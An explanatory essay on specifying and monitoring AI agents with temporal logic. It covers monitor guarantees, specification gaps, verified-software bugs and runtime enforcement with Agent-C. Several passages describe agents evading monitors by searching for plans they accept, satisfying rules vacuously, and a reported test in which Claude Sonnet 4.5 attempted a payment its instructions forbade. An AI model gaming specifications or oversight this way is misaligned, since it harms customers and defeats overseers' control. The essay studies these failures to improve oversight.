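*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) describes conformal prediction, which can guarantee a limit on the error rate without assuming much about the errors. In a simple version, a developer collects 99 plans known to be bad and has a detector score how suspicious each one looks. The monitor then rejects any plan that scores at least as high as the least suspicious of the 99. If a new bad plan comes from the same source, its score is equally likely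 to take any place among the 100, so the chance that it scores below all the others and gets past the monitor is at most 1%.

This reasoning depends on exchangeability, meaning that the new plan could swap places with any of the 99 without changing the probabilities. An optimiser breaks this condition because it searches for the plans with the lowest scores. The guarantee therefore covers bad plans that an agent produces by chance, but not those it finds by searching for plans the monitor accepts.

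Finally, developers can choose cautious thresholds, so that the monitor stops the agent whenever a violation is reasonably likely. Zhan and colleagues tried a version of this with the candle rule. In 100 runs over 20 tasks involving candles, GPT-5 had never completed a task both successfully and safely. They added a shield that puts out the candle whenever the robot is carrying it and a flammable object comes into view nearby. This made some runs safe, but the shield still failed in most of the tasks, partly because the robot wasn't facing the flammable object and partly because the shield didn't address other hazards, such as collisions. The shield would also have prevented the robot from completing a task that required a lit candle, such as lighting a table.

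A cautious monitor also stops a larger share of faultless runs as runs get longer. Suppose that a stricter threshold for the earlier monitor reduces missed violations from 1% to 0.1% but raises false alarms from 0.1% to 0.5% of steps. If errors are independent, the chance of missing at least one of 100 bad plans falls from 63% to about 10%, but the share of faultless 1,000-step runs that the monitor stops rises from 63% to more than 99%. A shop's staff could review each stopped run, but they would have to review nearly all the long ones.

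## What do written specifications leave out?

Suppose that every label is correct, so that *verified* is true only when the customer really is who they claim to be. Suppose also that the agent satisfies the refund formula in every session:

(¬refund W verified) ∧ G(approved → F refund)

Anything the shop would still reject is then part of the specification gap, such as the double payment or a refund to the wrong account. *Refund* is true whenever money goes out, no matter who receives it, so the agent can verify the customer, get approval, pay a stranger and still satisfy the formula.

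If the shop leaves approvals to the agent, the agent can also satisfy the payment clause by never approving anything, because the clause requires a refund only after an approval. This failure is easier to detect than the other two, because a program can find it without knowing what the shop wanted.

### Passing for the wrong reason

Hardware engineers ran into the same problem decades ago. They often require that every request in a circuit is eventually followed by a grant, which has the same form as the payment clause. A circuit that never sends a request satisfies this requirement. *Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic* (Armoni, Fix and colleagues, 2003) calls this vacuous satisfaction. Engineers can easily miss it because most verifiers show a counterexample when a formula fails but give no explanation when it holds. The paper quotes an IBM verification group as saying that,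 in its experience, vacuous passes in the first runs on a new hardware design always pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or its environment.

To check for vacuity, a program replaces one part of the formula with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy, and runs the verifier again. If the formula still holds, that part made no difference. In the payment clause, replacing F refund with "false" gives G(approved → false), which means the same as G ¬approved. An agent that never approves anything still satisfies the altered formula, so the duty to pay never affected it. The shop wants the altered formula to fail, because that means the agent sometimes approves refunds.

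The number of extra checks grows only in proportion to the length of the formula. Some formulas need more care because the same part can appear twice, and making it true can help satisfy the formula in one place and help violate it in the other. For example, G(p → p) is true whatever p means, but replacing one p at a time can make it false, which hides that p is irrelevant. Armoni and colleagues' method therefore varies both occurrences together.

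The check has to cover the agent's whole range of behaviour, because a single session without an approval may only mean that the customer wasn't entitled to a refund. Some vacuous passes are also harmless. For example, the payment clause would pass vacuously at a shop that had suspended refunds during a stocktake. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites studies in which engineers didn't consider every vacuous pass a problem.

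The check passes if even one approval is possible, so it won't catch an agent that refuses nearly everyone. To exclude that agent, the author needs another clause, such as G(eligible → F approved), and another proposition. The check also misses the double payment and the wrong account. In those runs every part of the formula works as intended, but the formula lacks the clauses that would rule out these errors.

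### Why the list keeps growing

The author can add a rule about accounts, but the agent might then pay the wrong amount, or pay correctly and cancel the customer's other orders. Two old problems in artificial intelligence help explain why such lists are hard to finish.

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969. They wanted to prove in logic that a person could hold a telephone conversation by looking up a number and dialling it. The proof needed a statement that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. They noted that with n actions and m changeable facts, an author might need up to mn such statements about what stays the same. For an agent with 50 tools and a database of 1,000 facts, that is up to 50,000 statements, such as "paying a refund does not change the delivery address".

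Later systems avoid most of this work with a default rule that a fact stays the same unless an action's description lists a change. The rule makes world models much shorter, although it depends on accurate descriptions. But it doesn't fill gaps in the specification. An LTL formula allows any change to a fact it doesn't mention, whereas a customer who asks for a refund assumes that their address and other orders won't change.

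McCarthy's later papers describe the qualification problem, which is the difficulty of listing every condition a rule depends on. A rowboat can take people across a river if it has oars, the oars are unbroken, they fit the rowlocks, and so on. However long the list, anyone can think of another condition. The payment clause has the same weakness. The agent should pay an approved refund unless the customer has decided to keep the goods, the bank has already reversed the charge, a court has frozen the account, or a clerk approved the wrong case.

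McCarthy's remedy, circumscription, was to assume that nothing abnormal is in the way unless the known facts imply that something is. The shop could write

G((approved ∧ ¬abnormal) → F refund)

This is short, but the labelling function for *abnormal* has to contain the list of exceptions. A conclusion that rests on "nothing abnormal" may also have to be withdrawn when someone learns a new fact, whereas an ordinary proof remains valid.

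### Leaving things as they were

An author who can't list every harm might be able to tell the agent to leave things alone instead. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) tried to do this for planning programs. They imagine a construction robot that fills a pothole as instructed but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway, and a software agent that meets its goal of reducing disk use below 90% by deleting irreplaceable documents.

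They propose two kinds of constraint. *Dont-disturb* requires that wherever a condition holds at the start, it still holds after every action in the plan. For a single fact p, this is the LTL formula p → G p. *Restore* is weaker and requires only that the condition hold again at the end, so an agent may decompress a file to search it if it compresses the file again afterward. *Dont-disturb* overrides the user's request, which in turn overrides *restore*.

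Both constraints use the starting state as the baseline, so the agent doesn't have to repair damage that was already there. This also means *dont-disturb* constraints can never contradict one another, because an agent that changes nothing satisfies them all.

The planner enforces *dont-disturb* by checking each new action before adding it to the plan. Suppose a constraint requires every document to remain on disk or have a copy on tape. If a new action would delete a document that has no copy, the planner can add an earlier step that copies it to tape, or it can reject the deletion and look for another plan. Weld and Etzioni also considered having the agent prove in a general temporal logic that each action was harmless, but judged this computationally intractable.

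The refund shop could protect its customers' addresses and their other orders with one line each. But *dont-disturb* can't protect the shop's bank balance, because every refund reduces it. Weld and Etzioni recognise this difficulty, noting that an omelette requires broken eggs and the question is how many. They suggest a constraint that limits the use of a resource to the minimum, but checking it might require the agent to examine every plan that achieves the goal. The double payment is this kind of failure, because the agent is supposed to spend the shop's money but spends too much.

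*Restore* works best where actions are easy to reverse. Most actions in a kitchen or a file system are, but a payment is much harder to reverse. The method also makes three assumptions that a general-purpose agent can't rely on: the agent has complete information, nothing else changes the world, and every action's description lists all its effects, including indirect ones.

### What an optimiser does to the things nobody mentioned

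The runs so far show that an agent may go wrong when its specification leaves something out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that under certain conditions it must go wrong. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, but the objective they give an agent includes only some of them. Improving one attribute uses resources that could have improved another.

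Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers value the sum of four attributes, which are ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. No attribute can fall below zero, and because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four can add up to no more than 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the designers tell the agent to maximise those two. The numbers in this table are invented.

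| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Agent's objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The agent does good work at first, because revenue and engagement start so low that increasing them is worth more than what the increase displaces. After the midway point, its objective keeps rising while the true value falls.

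The omitted attributes end at zero because the agent can increase its objective by reducing them. If diversity were above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase revenue, so it would not settle in that state.

In the table, the floor of zero limits the damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers cases with much lower floors. It states that the true value will eventually fall below any level, however low, if these conditions hold:

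- People want more of every attribute, and more of any attribute uses up more of the available resources.
- The objective omits at least one attribute and always rises with the ones it includes.
- The agent pushes the objective towards the highest value it can reach.
- For any level of true value, the feasible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
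- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives a related proof that any misspecification, however small, allows some catastrophic objective. But the proof relies on a contrived objective, and the paper suggests that the most natural objectives would be well aligned if they had to meet a strong enough condition.

### Satisfying a formula instead

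Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem doesn't apply directly to formulas, because an agent can satisfy a formula and stop. Suppose the designers require only that revenue and engagement add up to at least 10. The midway state and the end state both meet this requirement, so it doesn't favour either one. But if diversity takes effort to maintain, an agent that looks for the acceptable plan requiring the least effort will probably let diversity fall.

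A demanding requirement can also force the bad result. If revenue and engagement must add up to at least 14, then diversity and well-being can add up to at most 2, and the true value is at most 16.

Uncertainty gives the agent another reason to maximise, even with the capped scores that Dalrymple and colleagues chose to prevent it. An agent that maximises its probability of success can seldom reach 1, so it can nearly always do a little more. Suppose each attempted payment has an independent 1% chance of failing. Sending every refund twice raises the chance that the customer gets paid from 99% to 99.99%, and the refund formula permits this. Requiring a probability of at least 99% would remove the incentive.

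Often the formula only constrains an agent that is maximising something else, such as the number of requests it closes in an hour. The argument about omitted attributes still applies almost unchanged, with the formula's limits replacing the physical minimum. If the content service had to keep diversity at 5 or more, its agent would end with revenue and engagement at about 6.1 each, diversity at exactly 5 and well-being at zero. The true value would be about 17.2, better than 14.1 but well below 20.

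A limit on every valued attribute would cap the loss, but the author would have to list all of those attributes, and being unable to do so was the original problem. Setting a rough minimum for each attribute is still easier than deciding how much of one is worth how much of another.

### Contracts have the same gaps

Employers and clients have long given their agents incomplete instructions. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what should happen in every situation. Contracts are incomplete because drafters make mistakes, some terms are hard to enforce, and thinking through every possibility takes too much effort. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare misspecified objectives to such contracts. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the comparison to language models, for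 which a complete contract would have to define the right action and reward for every input-output pair.

Incomplete contracts between people still work fairly well because a structure outside the contract supports them. Suppose a shop pays a clerk a bonus for every refund processed. The clerk knows without being told that the shop doesn't want one customer paid twice, and a court would be unlikely to excuse the double payment just because the contract didn't forbid it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI that can connect an incomplete instruction to this outside structure, as people do.

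A verifier, by contrast, applies only the written terms. A shop that uses one gets consistent verdicts but loses the clerk's common sense, so it has to write down much more of what it wants.

### What testers found in verified software

Testers can measure how much this matters in software by looking for faults in programs that engineers have already proved correct. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several computers and coordinates them through a protocol known to be hard to program correctly.

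The researchers found 16 bugs in the verified systems, but none in the protocols, even though they searched for more than eight months. By comparison, 12 of the 555 bugs reported in four unverified systems over a year were in protocols. The totals aren't comparable, because the unverified systems are larger and have many users. Still, the absence of protocol bugs is good evidence that the proofs worked for the parts they covered.

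Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the unverified code that connects the proven program to the network and the disk. For example, Verdi's server crashed when a client's request arrived in parts, because its code was written for requests that arrive in one piece. Chapar's server was written for a reliable network but used a communication method that can lose or duplicate messages. These bugs fall under δ, the chance that the real environment differs from the model behind the proofs.

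Nine of the 11 made a server crash or stop responding. Verdi and Chapar had proofs that their servers would not give wrong answers, but neither project tried to prove that the servers would keep answering. A server that never answers would satisfy such a specification, just as a refund agent that does nothing satisfies the refund formula.

Three bugs were in the verification tools. In one case, when the theorem prover crashed, a script misread its output and the tool reported that any program had passed, even one that asserted a falsehood.

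The remaining two were in the specifications. IronFleet's specification didn't require the system to carry out each command exactly once, an omission similar to the one that permits a double refund. Networks sometimes deliver a command twice, so a system that adds $10 to an account needs to recognise duplicates. IronFleet's program did recognise them, but it still passed verification after Fonseca and colleagues disabled this by changing seven lines. They also proved that the specification allowed a single operation to leave a simple counter at any value.

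IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and didn't consider "exactly once" part of the property they had promised. No proof could settle the dispute, because it was about what users could expect.

Chapar's faulty specification was a check in a client program that handles photo uploads. The check was supposed to confirm that a photo existed whenever a message announced it. By mistake, it tested for the message again after the program had already found it. The check could therefore never fail, which is close to a vacuous pass.

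Compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions, show a similar pattern. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, compiles each with several compilers and compares the results. Csmith found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including CompCert, which comes with a proof that its translation is correct.

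Six of the CompCert bugs silently produced wrong code, and all six were in an early stage of the compiler that the proof didn't cover. Two more came from an omission in the formal description of a processor. One kind of instruction has room for only a 16-bit number, but the description left out this limit, so CompCert sometimes generated numbers that were too large. Another program, the assembler, caught the error.

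Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's middle stages after about six years of processor time, although the other compilers had many bugs there. Later versions of CompCert also had faults. A commenter on Regehr's *Trust, But Verify* reports that Csmith found unhandled cases in which a late stage of the compiler stopped with an internal error, which is safer than producing wrong code.

Formal specification thus removed a large and stubborn class of errors from these programs, and only a small share of the remaining bugs were omissions in the stated requirements. That share is probably a poor guide to general-purpose agents. Computer scientists had studied these protocols for decades, and the C language has a written standard, so the people who wrote the specifications knew in advance most of what correct behaviour involved. Testers can also report only the omissions they recognise,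 and Fonseca and colleagues admit that the omission in IronFleet wasn't obvious to them at first.

### Forbid, permit or revise

One response to these omissions is to specify only what must never happen, rather than describe success. To stop refunds going to strangers, the shop could add G(refund → original-account), which allows refunds only to the account that paid for the order.

But this is too strict if the customer has closed that account. Once the refund is approved, the payment clause requires a payment that the new rule forbids, so no run can satisfy both. An exception for closed accounts would let the agent pay any account, unless the author also defines an acceptable replacement. Prohibitions also don't give the agent a goal, so the goal has to come from somewhere else, usually an objective to maximise. The agent may then harm anything the rules don't protect if doing so increases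 that objective.

Another reply is to permit only listed actions. If the author forgets an action, the agent refuses to take it, which usually does less damage than a harmful action would. This suits a refund agent with five tools. However, permitted actions can still be harmful in combination. With 20 permitted calls there are about ten trillion possible sequences of ten calls, and the agent can issue the double refund by making one permitted call twice. A general-purpose agent also needs broad tools, such as a web browser or a command line, for most of its tasks, and listing those tools permits nearly everything they can do.

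Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse a more thorough version, in which the agent must leave every unmentioned attribute exactly as it is, so every gain in its objective is a real gain. They accept that it is hard to keep an agent from affecting a large and unknown set of things. The rule can also block all progress. In the content example, holding diversity and well-being at 7 uses 98 of the 100 units of resources, so revenue and engagement can't improve on their starting values, and the service never reaches the better midway state.

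The most promising reply is to revise the specification as developers find faults. They can look for some faults before deployment. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that randomly disables pieces of a program and checks whether the program still passes verification. If it does, the specification may not require what the disabled piece did. For three parts of IronFleet, the tool needed averages of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to expose the missing "exactly once" requirement. The tool can reveal a missing requirement only if the programmer has already implemented the behaviour it would require.

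After deployment, people can correct the objective as the agent works. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that without further assumptions, the safest policy is to switch the agent off at once, because it might sacrifice a huge amount of something the objective omits for a tiny gain before anyone looks. They get a better result by assuming that the agent wastes nothing and works slowly compared with how often people check on it. At each check, people can then tell it to improve the attributes that most need it, and the true value is guaranteed to rise until the next check. In the content example, those attributes are initially revenue and engagement, and someone who checked often enough would stop the agent at the midway state, which is the best possible.

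This guarantee depends on people being able to see the attributes they left out of the objective, and on the agent not interfering with their corrections. A shop would have to learn about these omissions mostly from complaints. If the agent pays the wrong account once in every 10,000 requests on average, there is about a 5% chance that it makes no such mistake in the first 30,000 requests. A shop can accept discovering misdirected refunds this way and tightening the formula afterwards, but nobody can rely on complaints to prevent a failure that must not happen even once.

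## Which tasks resist being put into logic?

The refund shop could at least write a first version of its specification and revise it. Some tasks are harder to specify, for reasons that need different remedies. The logic may be unable to express the requirement. An author may be able to express it, but there is no guarantee that an agent that learns by trial and error will meet it. Or nobody may know the requirement until they see the work.

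### Rules about more than one run

An LTL formula is true or false of a single trace, and an agent satisfies the formula if every trace it can produce does. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a rule against writing to the network after reading a file. If each step is one tool call, the rule in LTL is G(read → G ¬send).

Privacy often requires more. Suppose staff at the refund shop can mark customers as suspected fraudsters, and customers must not be able to find out whether they are marked. Here are three possible agents.

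| Agent | Reply to a marked customer | Reply to an unmarked customer | Keeps the secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | "Please wait" | "Please wait" | Yes |
| Fast | "Paid" | "Paid" | Yes |
| Selective | "Please wait" | "Paid" | No |

Suppose some LTL formula accepted exactly those agents that keep the secret. It would have to accept both traces of the slow agent and both traces of the fast agent. But each of the selective agent's traces is also a trace of the slow agent or the fast agent, so the formula would accept the selective agent too. Any other logic that evaluates traces one at a time fails for the same reason.

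Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on an agent's whole set of traces a hyperproperty. Their main example is noninterference, which requires that commands from users with access to secrets don't affect what other users see. To judge one trace, a checker has to determine whether the system could also produce the matching trace without those commands.

Removing some of an agent's possible behaviours can make it violate a hyperproperty that it used to satisfy, which can't happen with an LTL formula. For example, an agent that chooses between "please wait" and "paid" at random keeps the secret, but it starts to leak if an update leaves it only the selective agent's two traces.

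Richer logics can express many of these rules. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) introduced HyperLTL, which lets a formula refer to several traces at once. The shop could use it to require that the agent give the same replies in any two runs where customers make the same requests. To check such a rule, a verifier can run two copies of the system side by side and check an ordinary LTL formula on the pair (*Verifying Hyperliveness*, 2020). A monitor that watches one live session can't do this, because it doesn't see what the agent would have told the other customer. HyperLTL also has limits, and *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) addresses them by extending several more powerful logics so that their formulas can also refer to several traces.

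Requirements on averages can also depend on many runs. Clarkson and Schneider point out that a limit on mean response time across all runs is a hyperproperty, because one slow run may be acceptable if the others are fast.

Trade-offs also need quantities. Suppose the shop's specification allows an average wait of at most ten minutes and errors in at most 1% of requests. It accepts an agent that only just meets both limits and rejects one that averages 11 minutes but never makes an error, even though the shop might much prefer the second. To express that preference, the shop has to decide how to weigh errors against waiting. If one percentage point of errors is as bad as five minutes of waiting, the first agent scores 15 and the second 11, where lower is better. An agent optimising this score may then improve it at the expense of whatever the score omits.

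### Why "eventually" and "always" are hard to learn

An agent without a good world model has to learn from experience, usually by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and adjusts its policy according to the results. Its designers may want a guarantee that the learned policy is "probably approximately correct" (PAC). This means that, for two small numbers ε and δ chosen by the designers, the policy's chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples needed must also grow only moderately as the environment gets larger or as ε and δ get smaller.

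*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that a learning guarantee covering every environment is possible only for formulas that can always be decided within a fixed number of steps. "p is true now and at the next step" is such a formula. F p ("p is eventually true") and G p ("p is always true") are not, because a run that hasn't reached p may still reach it later, and a run in which p has always been true may still violate it later.

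They illustrate this with an agent that has two actions. Each time the agent tries one, it reaches the goal with probability p, and each time it tries the other, it falls into a dead end with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens. The agent doesn't know which action is which, and its formula is F *goal*. If it keeps choosing the right action, it is certain to reach the goal, however small p is, because it has unlimited time, but if it keeps choosing the wrong one, it never will.

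Suppose p is one in a million and the agent has 10,000 practice tries. The chance that it sees either outcome is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or only about 1%. In the other 99% of cases it has to guess, and a wrong guess means certain failure. For any δ below one half, the proof shows that the agent needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) samples. With δ at 10%, that is about 1,600 if p is one in a thousand and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since the agent doesn't know p, it can't tell how many samples are enough. The formula G *¬dead-end* has the same problem.

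A deadline solves this problem. If the agent has only 100 steps to reach the goal and p is one in a million, even the right action succeeds about 0.01% of the time, so choosing the wrong one makes almost no difference. The result therefore doesn't apply to the refund formula if the shop ends every session after, say, 50 steps, but it still applies to a standing instruction such as "never lose the customer database", which has no deadline.

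Knowing more about the environment can also restore the guarantee. For example, the smallest nonzero transition probability is enough. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) instead uses the recurrence time, which is roughly how long a run needs to settle into a set of states it will never leave and visit each of them twice. The algorithm explores because it assumes that any action it hasn't tried often enough leads to success.

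However, the recurrence time may be very long. Perez and colleagues derive an upper limit on it from the smallest transition probability. For an environment with ten states, no transition rarer than one in ten, and ε set to 0.1, that limit is about 600 billion steps. The true recurrence time can be far shorter, but the designers have to know it or a usable upper limit on it.

An agent that knows none of this can still find the best policy in the long run. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda et al., 2026) proves this for the task of reaching a given set of states, to which other LTL tasks can be reduced. The algorithm works in stages, guessing that the smallest transition probability is 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and halving ε and δ each time. Eventually the guess falls below the true value, and ε becomes smaller than the gap between the best policies and the rest.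 From then on, each stage finds an optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ. Because δ keeps halving, the number of stages that fail is almost certainly finite. But the stage at which the failures stop depends on facts about the environment that the agent doesn't know, so its designers can't use the proof to decide when to deploy it.

A proof based on a correct world model avoids these difficulties, but anyone who builds that model from experience faces the same trouble with rare events.

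### "Improve our onboarding guide"

A richer logic or more practice won't help if the author doesn't yet know what they want. Suppose a manager asks an agent to "improve our onboarding guide", which new employees read in their first week. The table shows an attempt to turn this request into checks.

| What the manager may want | What a program can check | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Up-to-date information | Links work, and every tool mentioned is on the current list | Whether the advice about each tool is good |
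| Full coverage | There is a section on each of 12 listed topics | Whether these are the right topics, and how much to say about each |
| Easy reading | The guide has at most 3,000 words | Whether a newcomer would understand it |
| A friendly tone | Very little | Nearly everything |
| Newcomers who settle in faster | They ask fewer questions in their first month | Whether they ask less because they know more |
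| No other changes | The agent edits no other file | Very little |

The manager could combine several of these checks into one formula:

(¬published W signed-off) ∧ G ¬other-file-changed ∧ F G(links-work ∧ topics-covered ∧ short)

On a trace that ends, F G p means p is true at the last step, so the guide has to pass the three checks when the agent finishes. An agent could satisfy the formula by repairing the links, writing one sentence on each topic and deleting every explanation. The check on newcomers' questions isn't in the formula because its result arrives after the trace has ended. That check would also reward a guide that discouraged people from asking.

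More checks would rule out some bad guides, but the manager may not yet have an opinion about many features of a good one. The refund shop had only forgotten a clause, and would have objected to a double payment if asked before the agent started work. The manager may need to read a shorter draft to realise that a rambling story about the company's early failures, now deleted, had made newcomers more willing to admit mistakes. Another manager might prefer the guide without the story.

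The manager could also write F *improved*, which is a valid LTL formula. But the labelling function would consist of the manager reading the draft and deciding whether it was better, so the formula would add nothing to the manager's opinion.

### Open texture

Words can also leave questions undecided even when everyone knows how to use them. In a 1945 passage quoted in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that most empirical concepts are "not delimited in all possible directions", which he called open texture. For example, we define gold to distinguish it from certain other metals, but not from every possible substance. Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart* lists some of Waismann's strange cases, including a gigantic cat and radioactive gold. A chemist might know everything about the radioactive metal and still have to decide whether to call it gold.

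The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a similar point about rules in 1958. In a passage reproduced in Harvard's *legal theory*, he imagined a rule against taking vehicles into a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra of debatable cases".

A formula such as G *¬vehicle-in-park* requires *vehicle-in-park* to be true or false in every case. If someone arrives on an electric scooter, the labelling function will return one or the other, even though the rule's author never considered scooters. The result may look like a fact about the world when it is a decision about what counts as a vehicle, made on the author's behalf by a programmer or a classifier.

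Lon Fuller's objection to Hart went further, insisting that the language of a rule could never determine a legal outcome by itself (Schauer, 2008, *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*). An ambulance is clearly a vehicle, but few people would want a rule against vehicles in the park to keep it from an injured child. The onboarding formula has the same weakness, since it forbids publication without a sign-off even if the current guide gives the wrong emergency number and the manager is on holiday.

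### Traffic law as a test

Traffic law shows how far experts can get in formalising vague rules with effort. Its rules are vague partly because courts have to decide cases with incomplete evidence, but a self-driving car records what happens around it and can apply a more precise test. Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich has worked on such tests for years. In an early paper, *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles*, Rizaldi and Althoff argued that a car shouldn't be held responsible for a collision if its makers can prove that it always obeys the formalised rules. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) also translated traffic rules into LTL in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, where they describe the original rules as "fuzzy and not well defined".

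In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues formalize nine rules for German motorways. They first collected the relevant laws and court decisions, then restated each rule in precise everyday language so that lawyers could check it. Next they defined the propositions and wrote the formulas in metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to operators like those of LTL. They replaced many vague terms with numerical thresholds.

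| Term | Test |
|---|---|
| Congestion | At least three vehicles ahead in the lane, each moving at 10 km/h or less |
| Slow-moving traffic | The same, at 30 km/h or less |
| Only slightly faster than the vehicle to the left | Less than 20 km/h faster |
| Braking abruptly on a clear road | Slowing by more than 2 metres per second, each second |
| Driving too slowly for the traffic flow | At least 54 km/h below the permitted or suggested speed |

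These thresholds are all reasonable, but the paper lists them as "user-defined parameters", and another team could choose differently. For example, the formula for a safe following distance assumes that the driver or computer reacts within 0.3 seconds. When both vehicles are travelling at 108 km/h, it requires a gap of about 11 metres. With a reaction time of one second, it would require about 32 metres.

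Maierhofer and colleagues tested the rules on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, each recorded for several seconds. Only 62.92% of the vehicles kept a safe distance and 77.92% kept to the speed limit. Every vehicle complied with the rules on stopping, on reversing or turning round, and on leaving a lane for emergency vehicles, but the situations these three rules address didn't occur in the recordings. Only 36.56% of vehicles obeyed all eight rules tested.

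Many drivers do speed and follow too closely, so this figure may be low because the formulas are detecting real offences. Some formulas may also be stricter than a court would be. The recordings can't separate these explanations, because no judge ruled on the same vehicles.

Intersections required more simplification. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, presents five rules, which leave out police signals, pedestrians, cyclists, buses and railway vehicles. The rules also assume that the car has a clear view of the whole intersection. The paper doesn't cover every situation, partly for lack of space. Maierhofer and colleagues plan to add pedestrians and cyclists, but a car that followed only the current rules would have none for these people, whom it could hurt most easily.

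The terms that were formalised required detailed choices. To avoid "endangering" another vehicle, for example, a car must not make it brake noticeably within 15 metres, and the two must leave enough time between them when they pass through the area where their paths cross. At a stop sign, a car must stop no more than a metre before the line and stand still for three seconds.

In recordings from two real intersections, about 90% of vehicles obeyed the stop-sign rule. Most of the vehicles never passed a stop sign, so the rate among those that did was lower. Some violators rolled through slowly, and others stopped on the line or just after it. In simulated traffic, about 18% of vehicles broke the traffic-light rule, mostly by stopping slightly too late. The formula doesn't distinguish between a car that stops just past the line and one that drives straight through a red light, and counts both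 as violations.

The Munich work is good evidence that people can make vague rules precise enough for a machine, but it had unusual advantages. The researchers could draw on statutes, court decisions and legal commentaries, and most of their propositions concern positions and speeds, which sensors can measure. The manager with the onboarding guide has no court decisions on what "friendly" means, and the next request may be unrelated.

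### A boundary around an open-ended task

Advocates of formal specification have a good reply to the onboarding example. The manager can leave "improve" in plain English and have the agent work inside a formal boundary, a set of rules about what it may do along the way:

(¬published W signed-off) ∧ G ¬other-file-changed ∧ G ¬external-email

These propositions all describe events that a computer can log, so the labels should mostly be reliable. The rules also apply whatever the manager means by "improve", and with small changes they would suit a sales brochure or a training manual. They would stop the agent from damaging the personnel records or sending an unapproved draft to the whole company.

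A boundary can also replace some rules that LTL can't express. Suppose the guide must not reveal anything about individual salaries. Checking whether the text depends on the salary file requires comparing runs with different salaries, whereas "never open the salary file" can be checked on a single run. If the agent follows that rule and has no other source of the same information, its text can't reveal what is in the file. But the rule may be too strict, for instance if the agent needs the file to describe the company's pay bands.

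Richer languages could allow more tasks to be expressed in logic. HyperLTL would allow more precise privacy rules, and the specification languages that ARIA plans may make other requirements easier to write. The extra precision is useful only if a verifier can still check the formula against a plan of realistic length. The manager would also still have to make any decisions that the specification depends on.

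The boundary also does little to prevent harm from what the agent writes. The new guide might tell employees to email their passwords to the help desk, leave out what to do in a fire, or misstate how much leave they get. The agent could make all of these mistakes while editing only the file it was allowed to edit. The manager could add a check for the fire instructions if they thought of it, but not a general check for bad advice. Computer code, legal advice and medical information raise the same problem, because people may rely on them after the agent has finished.

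The sign-off requirement is the most useful rule in the boundary against these harms. It guarantees that the guide won't appear until the manager has approved it, but not that the manager has read it carefully.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 1,000 such tasks fail without any checks, 20 because the agent damages something else and 80 because the work itself is bad. A perfect boundary without the sign-off rule would prevent the first 20 failures, reducing the failure rate from 10% to 8%. If reviewers then caught three-quarters of the bad work, the rate would fall to 2%. For an agent that mostly moves money or files, the proportions might be reversed, and the rules about actions would prevent most of the failures.

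Keeping the old guide would let the manager reverse a bad edit that got past review, but not what new employees had already done by following the edited guide, such as emailing their passwords.

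## What happens when formal rules are imposed on language-model agents?

A boundary like the one around the onboarding guide reduces risk only if the agent stays inside it, and stating the rules in a prompt doesn't ensure that. In a test from *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang et al., 2025), a simulated customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account instead of the credit card used for the order. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the payment, although its instructions forbade it. Runtime enforcement can block such a payment before it reaches the payment system.

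### How Agent-C checks a tool call

Kamath and colleagues built an enforcement program called Agent-C, which sits between the model and its tools. Developers write its rules in a small language designed for the purpose. One rule for a retail agent requires that, before it looks up an order, it has found the customer's account by email and the order belongs to that account. Agent-C translates this into first-order logic, which has variables for individual calls, orders and customers. Slightly simplified, the result is

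∀t (lookup(t) → ∃s (s < t ∧ identify(s) ∧ account(s) = owner(t)))

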